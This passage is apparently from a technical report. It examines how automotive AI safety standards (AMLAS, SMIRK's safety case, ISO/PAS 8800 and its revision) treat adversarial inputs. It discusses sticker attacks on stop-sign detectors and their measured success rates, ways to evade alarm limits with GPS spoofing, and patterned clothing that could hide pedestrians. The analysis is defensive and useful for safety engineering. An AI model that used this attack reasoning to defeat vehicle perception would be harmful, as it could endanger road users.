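| Frames right | Probability at p = 0.8 | Probability at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.5% | 5.1% |
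| 4 | 41.0% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% |
| Majority right | 94.2% | 5.8% |

At 80% per-frame accuracy, the vote removes most errors. If a sticker cuts per-frame accuracy to 20%, the vote lowers the system's accuracy further, to about 6%. More frames make both effects stronger. With 15 frames, the majority is right 99.6% of the time at 80% per-frame accuracy and 0.4% of the time at 20%.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Random sensor noise changes from frame to frame, but a sticker stays on the sign during the whole approach. A sticker that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, because the two frames are almost the same. In the extreme case, the detector is either right in all five frames or wrong in all five, and the vote is no more accurate than a single frame.

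An average accuracy can hide this. Suppose the detector is right in every frame for ordinary signs but in only 20% of frames for signs with a crafted sticker, and a quarter of the test signs have one. Its average accuracy is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 20% = 80%, as in the guidance's example. A developer who assumed independent errors would expect the vote to succeed 94% of the time. It would succeed 76% of the time, with the failures concentrated at the altered signs.

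The car would resist the sticker better if it stored a stop sign in memory after a single detection instead of requiring a majority vote. This goes further than Hawkins and colleagues, who suggest that a system may ignore brief gaps in the detection of a pedestrian it has already identified, since pedestrians do not suddenly disappear. With independent errors and 20% accuracy, at least one of five frames would be right 67% of the time. But if the detector reports a non-existent sign in 1% of frames, the limit in SR2, the car would also store a false sign in about 5% of five-frame series, whereas a majority vote would accept a false sign in about 0.001%.

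### Stickers on real signs and in real cars

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, then photographed it in a laboratory and filmed it from a moving vehicle. The model gave the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames. It was therefore right in at most 15.2% of the video frames, and a majority vote over five independent frames would be correct less than 3% of the time.

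The target was only a classifier, whereas a car's detector also has to find the sign in the scene, and from many distances. Other researchers soon replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), using data that the first team had shared. Later teams did design attacks that fooled detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The attackers changed traffic signs in ways that a person would find hard to notice, and consistently fooled the system in real driving without access to its model.

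A much broader test produced results less favorable to attackers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the inner workings of the cars' own detectors, so they generated each attack on two publicly available ones. An attacker without such access hopes that a design that fools one detector will transfer to another.

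Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, with one car recognising both. The researchers tested six attack designs on each of these five functions, making 30 combinations. They drove each car towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph, in sunshine on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign to the driver when it should have.

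Every run failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers. One of the two successful designs used the 2017 sticker experiment's method, which had previously transferred in fewer than 20% of cases.

The 6.67% figure is an average over designs, so it understates the risk from an attacker, who can choose the design that works. Against the vulnerable car's stop-sign function, the best design succeeded every time. An attacker who uses the best of the six designs for each function defeats one function out of five, or 20%. The tests also covered only existing attacks, so someone who designed a sticker for a particular car might do better.

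### Why the attacks often failed

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory was a major reason for the failures. To test this, they showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory after 60 seconds and discarded it only when they had passed its position.

This kind of memory makes it hard to hide a sign, since the sticker has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store it. But it makes a fake sign more effective, because one detection is enough. Suppose a car has m chances to memorise a sign and an attack succeeds at each chance with probability f. If the chances are independent,

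P(sign stays hidden) = fᵐ and P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a sign 3.1% of the time but makes a fake one appear 96.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues use a version of these formulas that allows f to vary with distance. They applied it to the three hiding attacks in the easiest setting for an attacker, who knows the model and designs the sticker for it:

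| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, the 2017 method | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, from 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, from 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

For attacks that had to transfer to an unknown model, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. Wang and colleagues estimate a much higher rate, 64.2%, for transferred fake signs from the SIB attack, but they did not test fake signs on the four cars.

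Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however, because one of the two cars that recognised stop signs had no memory and still resisted all six designs. The other had memory and was the only car that any design fooled. Differences between the cars' models and the publicly available detectors probably mattered too.

The estimates may also be too favourable to the defender. Multiplying the probabilities treats success at different distances as independent, the same doubtful assumption as in the frame vote. A sticker that works at every distance on half of all approaches hides the sign 50% of the time, not the 3.1% that multiplication gives. In the road tests, each design either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three, which fits strong correlation better than independence.

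The detector also has to recognise a stop sign in time for the car to stop. Wang and colleagues count an attack as failed if the car displays the sign at any time before passing it. The RP2 sticker hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but the model mostly found it again within 15 metres. A car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop, even with hard braking and no delay. Recognition within 15 metres may therefore be early enough to display the sign but too late to stop at the junction, which is why SR1 starts at 80 metres.

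Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, although they tested one model each from four of them. For a developer writing an AMLAS argument, the study supports the limited claim that a car's memory can defeat many stickers that fool its detector in single frames. The developer would still have to test that memory in their own car, at normal speeds and with stickers designed to defeat it.

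### SMIRK: a complete safety case in a simulator

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK to give researchers a complete example to inspect and reuse. They believe it is the first full application of AMLAS by people other than its creators. The safety case contains all 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes, and the code, trained model and 185 gigabytes of data are public. SMIRK exists only in simulation, and the team warns against using it in a real vehicle.

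The system watches for pedestrians on country roads and brakes if a collision is imminent. Its operational design domain is deliberately simple: a single-lane road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Radar first detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network called YOLOv5 then examines the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

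SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This requires the machine-learned part to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios and to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. More detailed requirements limit missed pedestrians, false detections, position errors and processing time.

Four robustness requirements cover all situations in the operational design domain and any upright pose, size or appearance. As worded, the last requirement covers a coat with a pattern designed to fool the detector, because the coat is part of a pedestrian's appearance. The evidence is much narrower, since the simulator offered eight human figures. The team used three for training and three others for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. None wore anything designed to deceive the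 model.

### The monitor and its side effects

The monitor is an out-of-distribution detector, which detects inputs unlike those in the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder learned from the training images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

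Borg and colleagues found the monitor unreliable at close range, so they used it only for objects at least 10 metres away. They also adopted the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", under which SMIRK permanently ignores an object after one rejection.

On 208,884 verification images, the monitor reduced false detections but caused the system to miss more pedestrians:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
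|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as worded, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK needs the monitor to stay within the limit on false detections. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the monitor meets every requirement, but the last row is questionable. That requirement says 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail, but the team used a limit of 3%.

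Most of the additional misses involved one figure, a construction worker. The detector alone missed him in 54 of 67,609 images, and the detector with the monitor missed him in 2,600. He accounts for 92% of the pedestrians the monitor wrongly rejected. The likely reason is his work clothes, since the figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes.

The results also show that misses cluster in neighbouring frames even without an attack, contrary to the independence assumption behind frame voting. With the monitor, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 2.3%, roughly six times as high. For the detector alone, it was about 70 times as high as independence would predict.

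In simulated driving, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked in the remaining 13 scenarios, which used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Borg and colleagues repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings. These are average-case tests, and the team suggests adding a search for failures.

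### What the SMIRK safety case says about attacks

Borg and colleagues mention attacks and security in three places. In the background section, they explain that they do not discuss security because SOTIF excludes "antagonistic attacks". In a list of quality goals, they give security low priority for the same reason. In the conclusion, they write that there are good reasons to consider safety and cybersecurity together, and that they plan to use SMIRK to study adversarial attacks.

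The exclusion is stated openly, but not in the argument itself, so a reader who looked only at the diagrams would not learn of it. SMIRK's system safety process followed ISO 26262 and SOTIF, neither of which led the team to consider an attacker. Under assumption A1.1, the machine-learned component therefore inherited no requirement about crafted inputs.

SMIRK's erroneous behaviour log describes partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's weakness at close range. It has no entry about attackers, although the 2021 guidance requires developers to consider adversarial behaviours, and Borg and colleagues do not refer the matter to a cybersecurity process. A careful team can therefore produce all 34 artefacts and call the safety case complete without considering adversaries, though one case cannot show how most developers read AMLAS.

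The monitor gives little protection against someone who wants to hide a pedestrian. SMIRK runs it only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so if a patterned coat fools the detector, the monitor never checks the image. Even if the detector finds the pedestrian, the coat could still work by looking unfamiliar, because SMIRK will not brake for that person at all once the monitor has rejected a single frame. An attacker would have to fool the sign-reading cars at every moment, because they store earlier detections.

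The monitor is meant to prevent false braking because Borg and colleagues judge that a driver can usually still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but has no chance to counteract sudden braking for a false one. The monitor rejected every plain shape in the tests, but nobody had designed those shapes to be both detected as pedestrians and accepted by the monitor as familiar data. The monitor's software library also offers methods for detecting adversarial inputs, but the team used only its method for outliers. Because the model and data are public, other researchers can run the adversarial attacks that the tests left out and add the results to the safety case.

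## ISO/PAS 8800: safety of AI in road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with many of the same tasks as AMLAS, but it comes from a standards body, and a developer can claim conformity with it. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Perception is only one such use, and ISO also mentions an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, a case that ISO 21448 does not cover.

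Some licence holders have described the requirements in public. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates many of the "shall" requirements and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Hawkins wrote it for BSI, the British standards body, and belongs to the BSI committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) cites individual clauses on the causes of errors and on safety analysis. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues work at the chip company NVIDIA and studied which methods of explaining a model's behaviour produce the evidence that safety standards require.

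### A document that starts after the hazard analysis

ISO extended two existing standards instead of designing a separate safety process. Developers address an AI system's malfunctions under an adapted ISO 26262 and its functional insufficiencies under an extended ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a whole and to the AI models in it, such as a trained network, while ISO 26262 applies to the conventional software that prepares the models' input or processes their output. In a stop-sign reader, the detector would fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and the software that evens out the lighting in the image under ISO 26262. A conventional filter that blurs small, high-contrast patches to protect the detector from stickers would also fall under ISO 26262.

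ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis or risk analysis, which belong to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or under specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 therefore assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates and similar targets for the AI component. According to the framework, no one has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request.

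For crafted inputs, the effect is similar to that of assumption A1.1 in AMLAS. If the vehicle team's hazard analysis omits tampering, the AI team receives no requirement about it. Clause 6.2 covers the exchange between the two teams, but its title, "Interactions with encompassing system-level safety activities", refers only to safety.

A hazard analysis can include attackers, however. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combined the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with a TARA for camera-based perception. They list misclassification caused by crafted inputs as a safety hazard, and derive from it the safety goal that perception models should be robust against adversarial manipulation of the sensor inputs or the environment. A vehicle team that adopted this goal could give it to the AI team as a safety requirement,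 and ISO/PAS 8800 would then apply to it as to any other. They propose the combined analysis because they believe that neither analysis alone covers the weaknesses of neural networks, so their example is a suggestion rather than evidence of normal practice.

ISO's introduction also contains a table of related publications on AI safety. It lists ISO/IEC 22989 (AI terminology), ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI in safety functions), ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083, but not the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This suggests that the committee did not consider the cybersecurity process closely related to its document, because the table includes ISO 26262, which is not specifically about AI. However, ISO/SAE 21434 could have been omitted because it is not about AI safety, and a clause or note could still refer to it.

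### From triggering condition to hazard

Clause 6.7 contains a causal model of how AI errors arise. As Priyadershi and colleagues report, the chain starts when a triggering condition brings out a fault or a functional insufficiency, and the result is an AI error. The error can then spread from one component through the AI system. A designed sticker fits the model without any adjustment:

| Link in the chain | Stop-sign example |
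|---|---|
| Root cause | Training images without crafted stickers, and a network that overreacts to small patterns |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector misses signs that carry certain patterns |
| Triggering condition | Someone puts such a pattern on a stop sign |
| AI error in a component | The detector draws no box round the sign |
| AI error at system level | The AI system reports no stop sign to the car |
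| Hazardous behaviour | The car enters the junction without stopping |

Developers can intervene at several links in the causal chain, for instance by retraining the detector or checking its output against a map. Skoglund and colleagues explain that the root cause of an AI error may lie in the safety requirements, the dataset or the design of the model. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) had already proposed basing safety arguments on the relationships between failures and their causes.

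The causal chain does not depend on intent. A football sticker placed by a bored teenager can activate the same insufficiency, and lead to the same error, as a sticker placed by an attacker. The two events differ in how often they occur, which the causal model does not specify.

Developers need the figure if they want to compare the result with a numerical risk target. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, use a target of at most 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre as an illustration. Let r₀ be the rate of such events on untouched roads, a the number of altered signs that a car meets per kilometre, and q the probability that an altered sign causes an event. The total rate is

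r = r₀ + a × q.

If test cars drive 3 million kilometres without an event, the developer can be 95% confident that r₀ is below 10⁻⁶. The test doesn't measure a × q if nobody altered a sign. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres a day, and someone puts a sticker on one sign that the fleet's cars pass 1,000 times a day. Then a = 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 10⁻⁴. If the sticker causes an event on one pass in five, it adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ events per kilometre, which is 20 times the target. Developers can measure q by testing stickers, but a depends on which signs other people alter.

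### Whether a crafted input causes an "output insufficiency"

According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. If an AI element misses a stop sign because a sticker hides it, it is debatable whether the failure is an output insufficiency, though it is not a random hardware error.

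The causal model favours including adversarial attacks. In ISO 21448, an output insufficiency is roughly the inadequate output that results when a condition triggers a functional insufficiency in a component, as happens when the detector misses the altered sign. The miss could even be called a systematic error, since the same image produces the same wrong answer every time and only a design change will remove the problem. ISO's list of what the document does not cover includes special vehicles and software tools that use AI, but not attacks. ISO 21448 does exclude attacks, and the committee could have copied that exclusion if it had wanted to leave them out.

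The case for leaving adversarial attacks out of ISO/PAS 8800 is that ISO describes the document as a tailoring or extension of ISO 21448 for AI elements, and ISO 21448 does not apply to cybersecurity threats. An extension to AI does not obviously bring back a subject that the parent standard excludes. Engineers also tend to class such attacks as a security problem. *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) describes stickers on road signs under security risks and ISO/PAS 8800 under safety standards. It covers AI security standards separately, including ISO/IEC 27090, which was then at an early stage. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi all work for the HORIBA group, whose subsidiary HORIBA MIRA advises car makers on safety and security.

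ISO 21448 also excludes feature abuse, its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand might be an example. The standard does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking away from the road while an assistance system steers. The term "feature abuse" does not fit altering a stop sign well, because the person who alters the sign is not using the car's system. If ISO 21448 excludes the sticker, it probably does so because the sticker is a cybersecurity threat, but that classification is also debatable when nobody has touched the car's electronics.

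The first reading fits the published scope better, because the scope describes the kind of error but not who caused it. A developer may therefore address stickers under ISO/PAS 8800, but any duty to do so would have to come from the numbered clauses.

### Clause 9: deriving AI safety requirements

Under clause 9, the AI team turns the requirements it receives from the vehicle team into more detailed ones. As Hawkins restates the clause, the team must refine its definition of the input space, meaning the inputs that the system has to handle. Each detailed requirement must trace back to a requirement from the vehicle team, an assumption or a critical scenario, or address possible causes of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The team must also justify the detailed requirements as a reasonable way to meet the original ones or to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies.

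A requirement to recognise signs with crafted stickers would easily satisfy these rules, since it could trace back to the vehicle team's requirement to find stop signs or address the sticker as a triggering condition. But none of the duties that Hawkins restates obliges the team to write such a requirement.

The definition of the input space affects whether the AI team has to consider stickers on road signs. Hawkins divides the input space into a semantic part, which describes the road situations, and a syntactic part, which describes the data, such as image size and resolution. A photograph of a sign with a sticker has the same format as any other, so the syntactic part does not exclude it. If the semantic part includes signs that are up to half covered, a sign with a small sticker is inside the input space. If it includes only unaltered signs, the sign with the sticker is outside, and the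 AI team can fulfil all its requirements without considering stickers.

Clause 9 also requires the AI team to tell the vehicle team if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space. If the AI team's tests showed that stickers hide signs from the system, the team would have to report this, at least if its requirements covered signs with stickers. The vehicle team could then add a check against a map. An AI team that never tested stickers would have no such result to report.

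Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give an example of the derivation. Their module decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the steering wheel. The danger is that the car offers hands-off driving because it locates itself on a motorway when it is on an ordinary road beside it. They start from a single SOTIF requirement and derive more detailed ones from several sources, including a set of AI safety properties, one of which is robustness. Under their robustness requirement, the module must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the GPS position is wrong by up to 5 metres, the camera images are noisy or blurred, or there is light to moderate rain or fog.

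These are all natural variations, and the limit applies to an average. Suppose the module relied on GPS alone and 0.8% of the test positions lay within 5 metres of the boundary of the permitted area. A position error of up to 5 metres could change the answer only at those positions, so accuracy would fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. The module would pass even if it were wrong at every test position near the boundary, which is where someone transmitting false GPS signals would choose to attack.

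The same caution applies to two other requirements in the example. The car must alert the driver if its position estimate drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, and the module must check every 10 minutes whether GPS drift exceeds 10 metres. An attacker who moved the GPS position by 2.5 metres every 30 seconds would stay below the first limit. The position could then shift by 50 metres between two of the 10-minute checks, unless camera or radar data contradicted it. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the requirements as a proof of concept for gradual sensor errors, which don't adapt to the alarm limits as an attacker who knew them could.

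### Clauses 10 and 11: measures and data

Clause 10, on design, requires developers to define "sufficient measures" to ensure that each AI component fulfils its safety requirements and to reduce the risk from its errors. Hawkins reports that developers must also argue that the chosen measures are effective. Without that argument, an assessor could hardly check whether the measures are sufficient. If a project has a requirement about stickers, the argument for training on crafted inputs or for checking a map would belong under this clause.

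Clause 11 covers data and requires developers to analyse their datasets for insufficiencies that could lead to a violation of the AI safety requirements, and to specify countermeasures. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, the relevant data properties include completeness and representativeness. Representativeness is useful for natural variation but works against crafted inputs. Cars almost never encounter crafted stickers, so a dataset that faithfully represents ordinary traffic contains almost none. Completeness could help, but only if the developer has specified that a complete dataset must include crafted stickers.

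### Clause 12: testing

Clause 12 requires developers to verify that the AI system conforms to its safety requirements and to provide evidence for confidence in the "absence of unintended functionality and properties". Of the requirements that Hawkins restates, this second one is the best basis for demanding tests with crafted inputs. A detector that misses a stop sign because of a small pattern has an unintended property in the ordinary sense of the words, so an assessor could reasonably ask how the developer knows that this weakness is absent.

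A developer could cite good results in rain, fog and poor light as grounds for confidence, without searching for attacks. Test cases must verify the requirements within the specified input space, but that space may exclude altered signs. The restated requirements also do not specify what an attacker can change or how many attacks may succeed.

For deriving test cases, developers must follow best practice and use an appropriate combination of methods from ISO 26262. Some of these suit crafted inputs better than others:

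- **Equivalence classes.** A tester groups inputs that the software should treat alike and tests a few from each group. This works for a program that compares a car's speed with a limit, where 35 and 36 mph lead to the same branch. It fails for a group such as "signs with 10% of their surface covered", because the detector may read almost all of them and miss the one with a designed pattern.
- **Boundary values.** A tester tries the extremes of each range, for example the largest permitted sticker. But the design of a sticker can matter more than its size.
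- **Error guessing.** A tester writes tests for mistakes that knowledge or experience suggests. Stop-sign stickers have been well known since 2017, so a competent tester could be expected to think of them.

An assessor could also cite the last method as a reason to include stickers. A developer could reply that trying a few published designs satisfies it. The cars that Wang and colleagues tested resisted most such designs, so a new sticker made for a particular car would be a harder test.

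Skoglund and colleagues suggest that developers add AI-specific tests, such as gradient-based search. Attackers also use this step-by-step method, so the test can provide evidence about the worst case. However, Skoglund and colleagues do not attribute their list of tests to clause 12, so it does not show that ISO/PAS 8800 mentions gradient-based search.

Their own experiment concerns natural disturbances. They fed systematically disturbed sensor values to a model that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. Underestimates are the most dangerous errors because they can lead to overcharging, which may overheat the battery. They call the technique fault injection and note that cybersecurity evaluators may call it attack injection. A laboratory could use much of the same equipment for an adversarial test, replacing typical sensor faults with the disturbances that make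 the estimate worst.

Hawkins's stop-sign example includes no crafted inputs either. Its robustness requirement covers the same six features as the example by Paterson and colleagues, from rain to damage, and its test increases the fog until the detector fails. The example shows that someone close to the committee could illustrate clauses 9 to 12 without mentioning attackers. However, Hawkins notes that it does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so the document may still contain requirements about them.

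In the example, the team saves effort by starting from a network that an autonomous truck already uses, including its learned parameters. An attacker with access to the truck's model could use it to design adversarial stickers, then try them against the car. Stickers designed to fool one model often fail against an unrelated one, but two models with a common origin may share more weaknesses.

### Clause 13: safety analysis

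Safety analysis starts from possible errors and looks for their causes and effects. Priyadershi and colleagues report that clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require developers to identify the AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies in the causal chain. Abbaspour and colleagues list suitable techniques, including fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail and what would result.

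In a fault tree for "the car does not stop at a stop sign", one cause is "the detector misses the sign". The analyst can list fog, dirt and a crafted sticker as reasons for the miss, but the technique does not prompt them to consider the sticker. As with the erroneous behaviour log in AMLAS, the result depends on whether someone thinks of an attacker.

Learning the causes from driving data instead would not solve this. Priyadershi and colleagues applied several methods to an AI driving model, using 1,996 real driving clips altered in seven ways: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly blocked sensor. A simple comparison of clean and altered clips showed that all seven changes affected the planned path. The researchers also fitted a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It consistently connected brightness, darkness and noise to the planned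 path but never included the other four changes.

A safety engineer who trusted the graph could therefore overlook rain and fog, even though both were in the data. The graph could not have shown the effect of a crafted sticker, because the data didn't include one. Priyadershi and colleagues argue that causal graphs produce the right type of evidence for this clause, but warn that the content may be wrong. They acknowledge that they are interpreting the clause when they say it needs causal evidence in the strict statistical sense.

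Clause 13.4.2 offers a more direct route because it concerns safety analysis based on test results. According to Skoglund and colleagues, the developer typically estimates the risk from a failed test, looks for the root cause and then changes the requirements, data, model or development process. Once a developer has run a test with a sticker, a failure could go through the same steps as a failed test in fog, and the developer would not need to decide whether the sticker counts as a security problem.

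### Clause 14: measures in operation

Clause 14 applies once cars are on the road. Its subclauses cover technical safety measures, field data, evaluation of risks found in the field, countermeasures, and retraining and re-approval. Developers must also re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers must have ways to respond to unacceptable risks and must re-approve a modified AI system before releasing it.

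These duties could bring crafted inputs into an assurance argument that originally left them out. Suppose cars begin to miss stop signs in one city and investigators find the same sticker on each sign. The developer now has field evidence of a triggering condition, even if the original definition of the input space excluded such stickers. An assurance argument that ignored this evidence at the next re-evaluation would be hard to defend.

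The route has two weaknesses. It begins only after cars have encountered an attack, and the developer may not notice the attack, because a car that misses a sign usually has no record that the sign was there. Comparing detections from many cars with a map would help reveal missed signs. For example, if 50 cars report a sign at a junction in May and none do in June, someone should inspect the sign.

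Subclause 14.6.3 is titled "Safe operation guidance and misuse prevention in the field". In a vehicle standard, misuse normally means incorrect use by drivers, and operating guidance is also written for them. The title gives little reason to think the subclause covers attempts by people outside the car to deceive its AI system.

### What the annexes may contain

All eight annexes are informative, so nothing in them binds a developer. They could still show whether the committee had crafted inputs in mind. The contents list of a draft from August 2024, which ISO made public in a preview, gives more detailed headings than the published edition's list. None of them contains the words "attack", "adversarial", "malicious" or "security". Several subjects could nevertheless include crafted inputs:

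| Annex | Subject | How crafted inputs could appear |
|---|---|---|
| B | Example assurance argument for supervised learning | As a claim, or as an assumption that nobody tampers with signs |
| D | Safety-related properties of AI systems | As part of the meaning of robustness |
| G.3.3 | Distributional shift and its mitigation | As one reason why inputs differ from the training data |
| G.4.2 | Robust learning | As training examples designed to mislead the model |
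| G.6 | Alignment of intention | As a kind of test |

Annex B would be the most useful place for developers, who often start from an existing example. The draft's example has assurance claim points, where a developer attaches a separate argument for trusting an assumption, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence. One concerns an assumption labelled A2, whose content is not clear from the headings. A developer who assumes that nobody alters signs to deceive the detector would have to justify that assumption at a claim point.

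Pavlitska and colleagues report that the model's safety-related properties in ISO/PAS 8800 include robustness, generalisation capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness, and that the document recommends robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation. They contrast it with UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, which explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities. They date ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022, two years before its publication, so the comparison is weak evidence about the final text.

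"Robust learning" is the heading that most suggests adversarial robustness. Researchers often use the phrase for training on crafted inputs, which makes a model harder to attack, but also for training that tolerates wrong labels or noisy images. The subclause takes up about a page at most in the draft, which leaves little room for a detailed method. A crafted sticker also fits the heading "distributional shift", but training on newer data, a common remedy, would not stop an attacker for long.

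ISO/PAS 8800 includes "Adversarial Testing" and "Robustness Testing" among its proposed methods for value alignment, according to *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026). ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". The paper, by researchers from York and Jaguar Land Rover, studies cars that take spoken commands through a large language model. It interprets adversarial testing as checking such a model for harmful capabilities or for problems in its particular use.

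That differs from testing a stop-sign detector with stickers. A tester might try to talk a language model into a dangerous manoeuvre and judge whether its answer respects what people want. The methods probably come from G.6, since its title refers to alignment, and they would therefore be informative. Feakins and colleagues also say that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment. A developer could cite the phrase to support adversarial tests in general, but it is not a requirement for perception models.

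### Malicious inputs in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives general guidance on AI in safety functions for any industry. Its clause on properties and risk factors includes a subclause on resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs, which covers general mitigations and adversarial machine learning. The report thus treats such inputs as a functional safety concern. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

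ISO originally proposed that ISO/PAS 8800 build on TR 5469. The published introduction lists the parts of TR 5469 that the committee considered and adapted: safety properties, virtual and physical testing, confidence in AI development frameworks, and patterns for redundant architectures. The list does not mention malicious inputs, but safety properties could include them, since TR 5469 discusses them together with properties and risk factors.

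The committee seems unlikely to have carried over the subclause as a unit, because the draft contents list has no corresponding heading. Pavlitska and colleagues' list of properties in ISO/PAS 8800 also omits resilience to attack, but this is weak evidence because their summary of TR 5469 omits malicious inputs too. Some of the material may remain under robustness or robust learning. The public text is not enough to settle this, but a licence holder could check it quickly.

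### The revision

ISO is replacing the single ISO/PAS 8800 document with a series of full International Standards. The committee first proposed to publish the parts as Publicly Available Specifications, then abandoned this plan. It dropped *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* on 16 March 2026, two weeks after ISO recorded a proposal for an International Standard on the same subject.

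On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the series' terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle for every kind of AI and every application. Both are at the first stage after approval, so no draft of their clauses is public. Later parts may add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning, and a specific requirement on crafted inputs to perception models would fit better there than in Part 2.

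A technical report, ISO/TR 25016, is also under way. Work began on 2 June 2026 in the working group on safety and artificial intelligence, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* from DIN, the German standards body. A worked example with an attacked road sign would help developers, but a technical report could not require them to follow it.

No scope published so far mentions security:

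| Document | Risk in its scope | Security mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposal for ISO/PAS 8800 | Insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour of AI | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors | No |
| ISO 8800-1 and ISO 8800-2 (registered 2026) | AI errors | No |
| ISO/TR 25016 (begun 2026) | DIN gives no scope | – |

The new wording could still change how the standard treats crafted inputs. "AI errors" replaces the three categories of 2024, so a developer would no longer have to ask whether a sticker causes an output insufficiency. In the 2024 causal model, a missed stop sign is an AI error if a triggering condition, such as a sticker, has activated a functional insufficiency. Part 1 will define "AI error" for the whole series, and the committee could add a note to the definition that either includes deliberately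 provoked errors or assigns them to ISO/SAE 21434.

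## ISO/TS 5083: safety of automated driving systems

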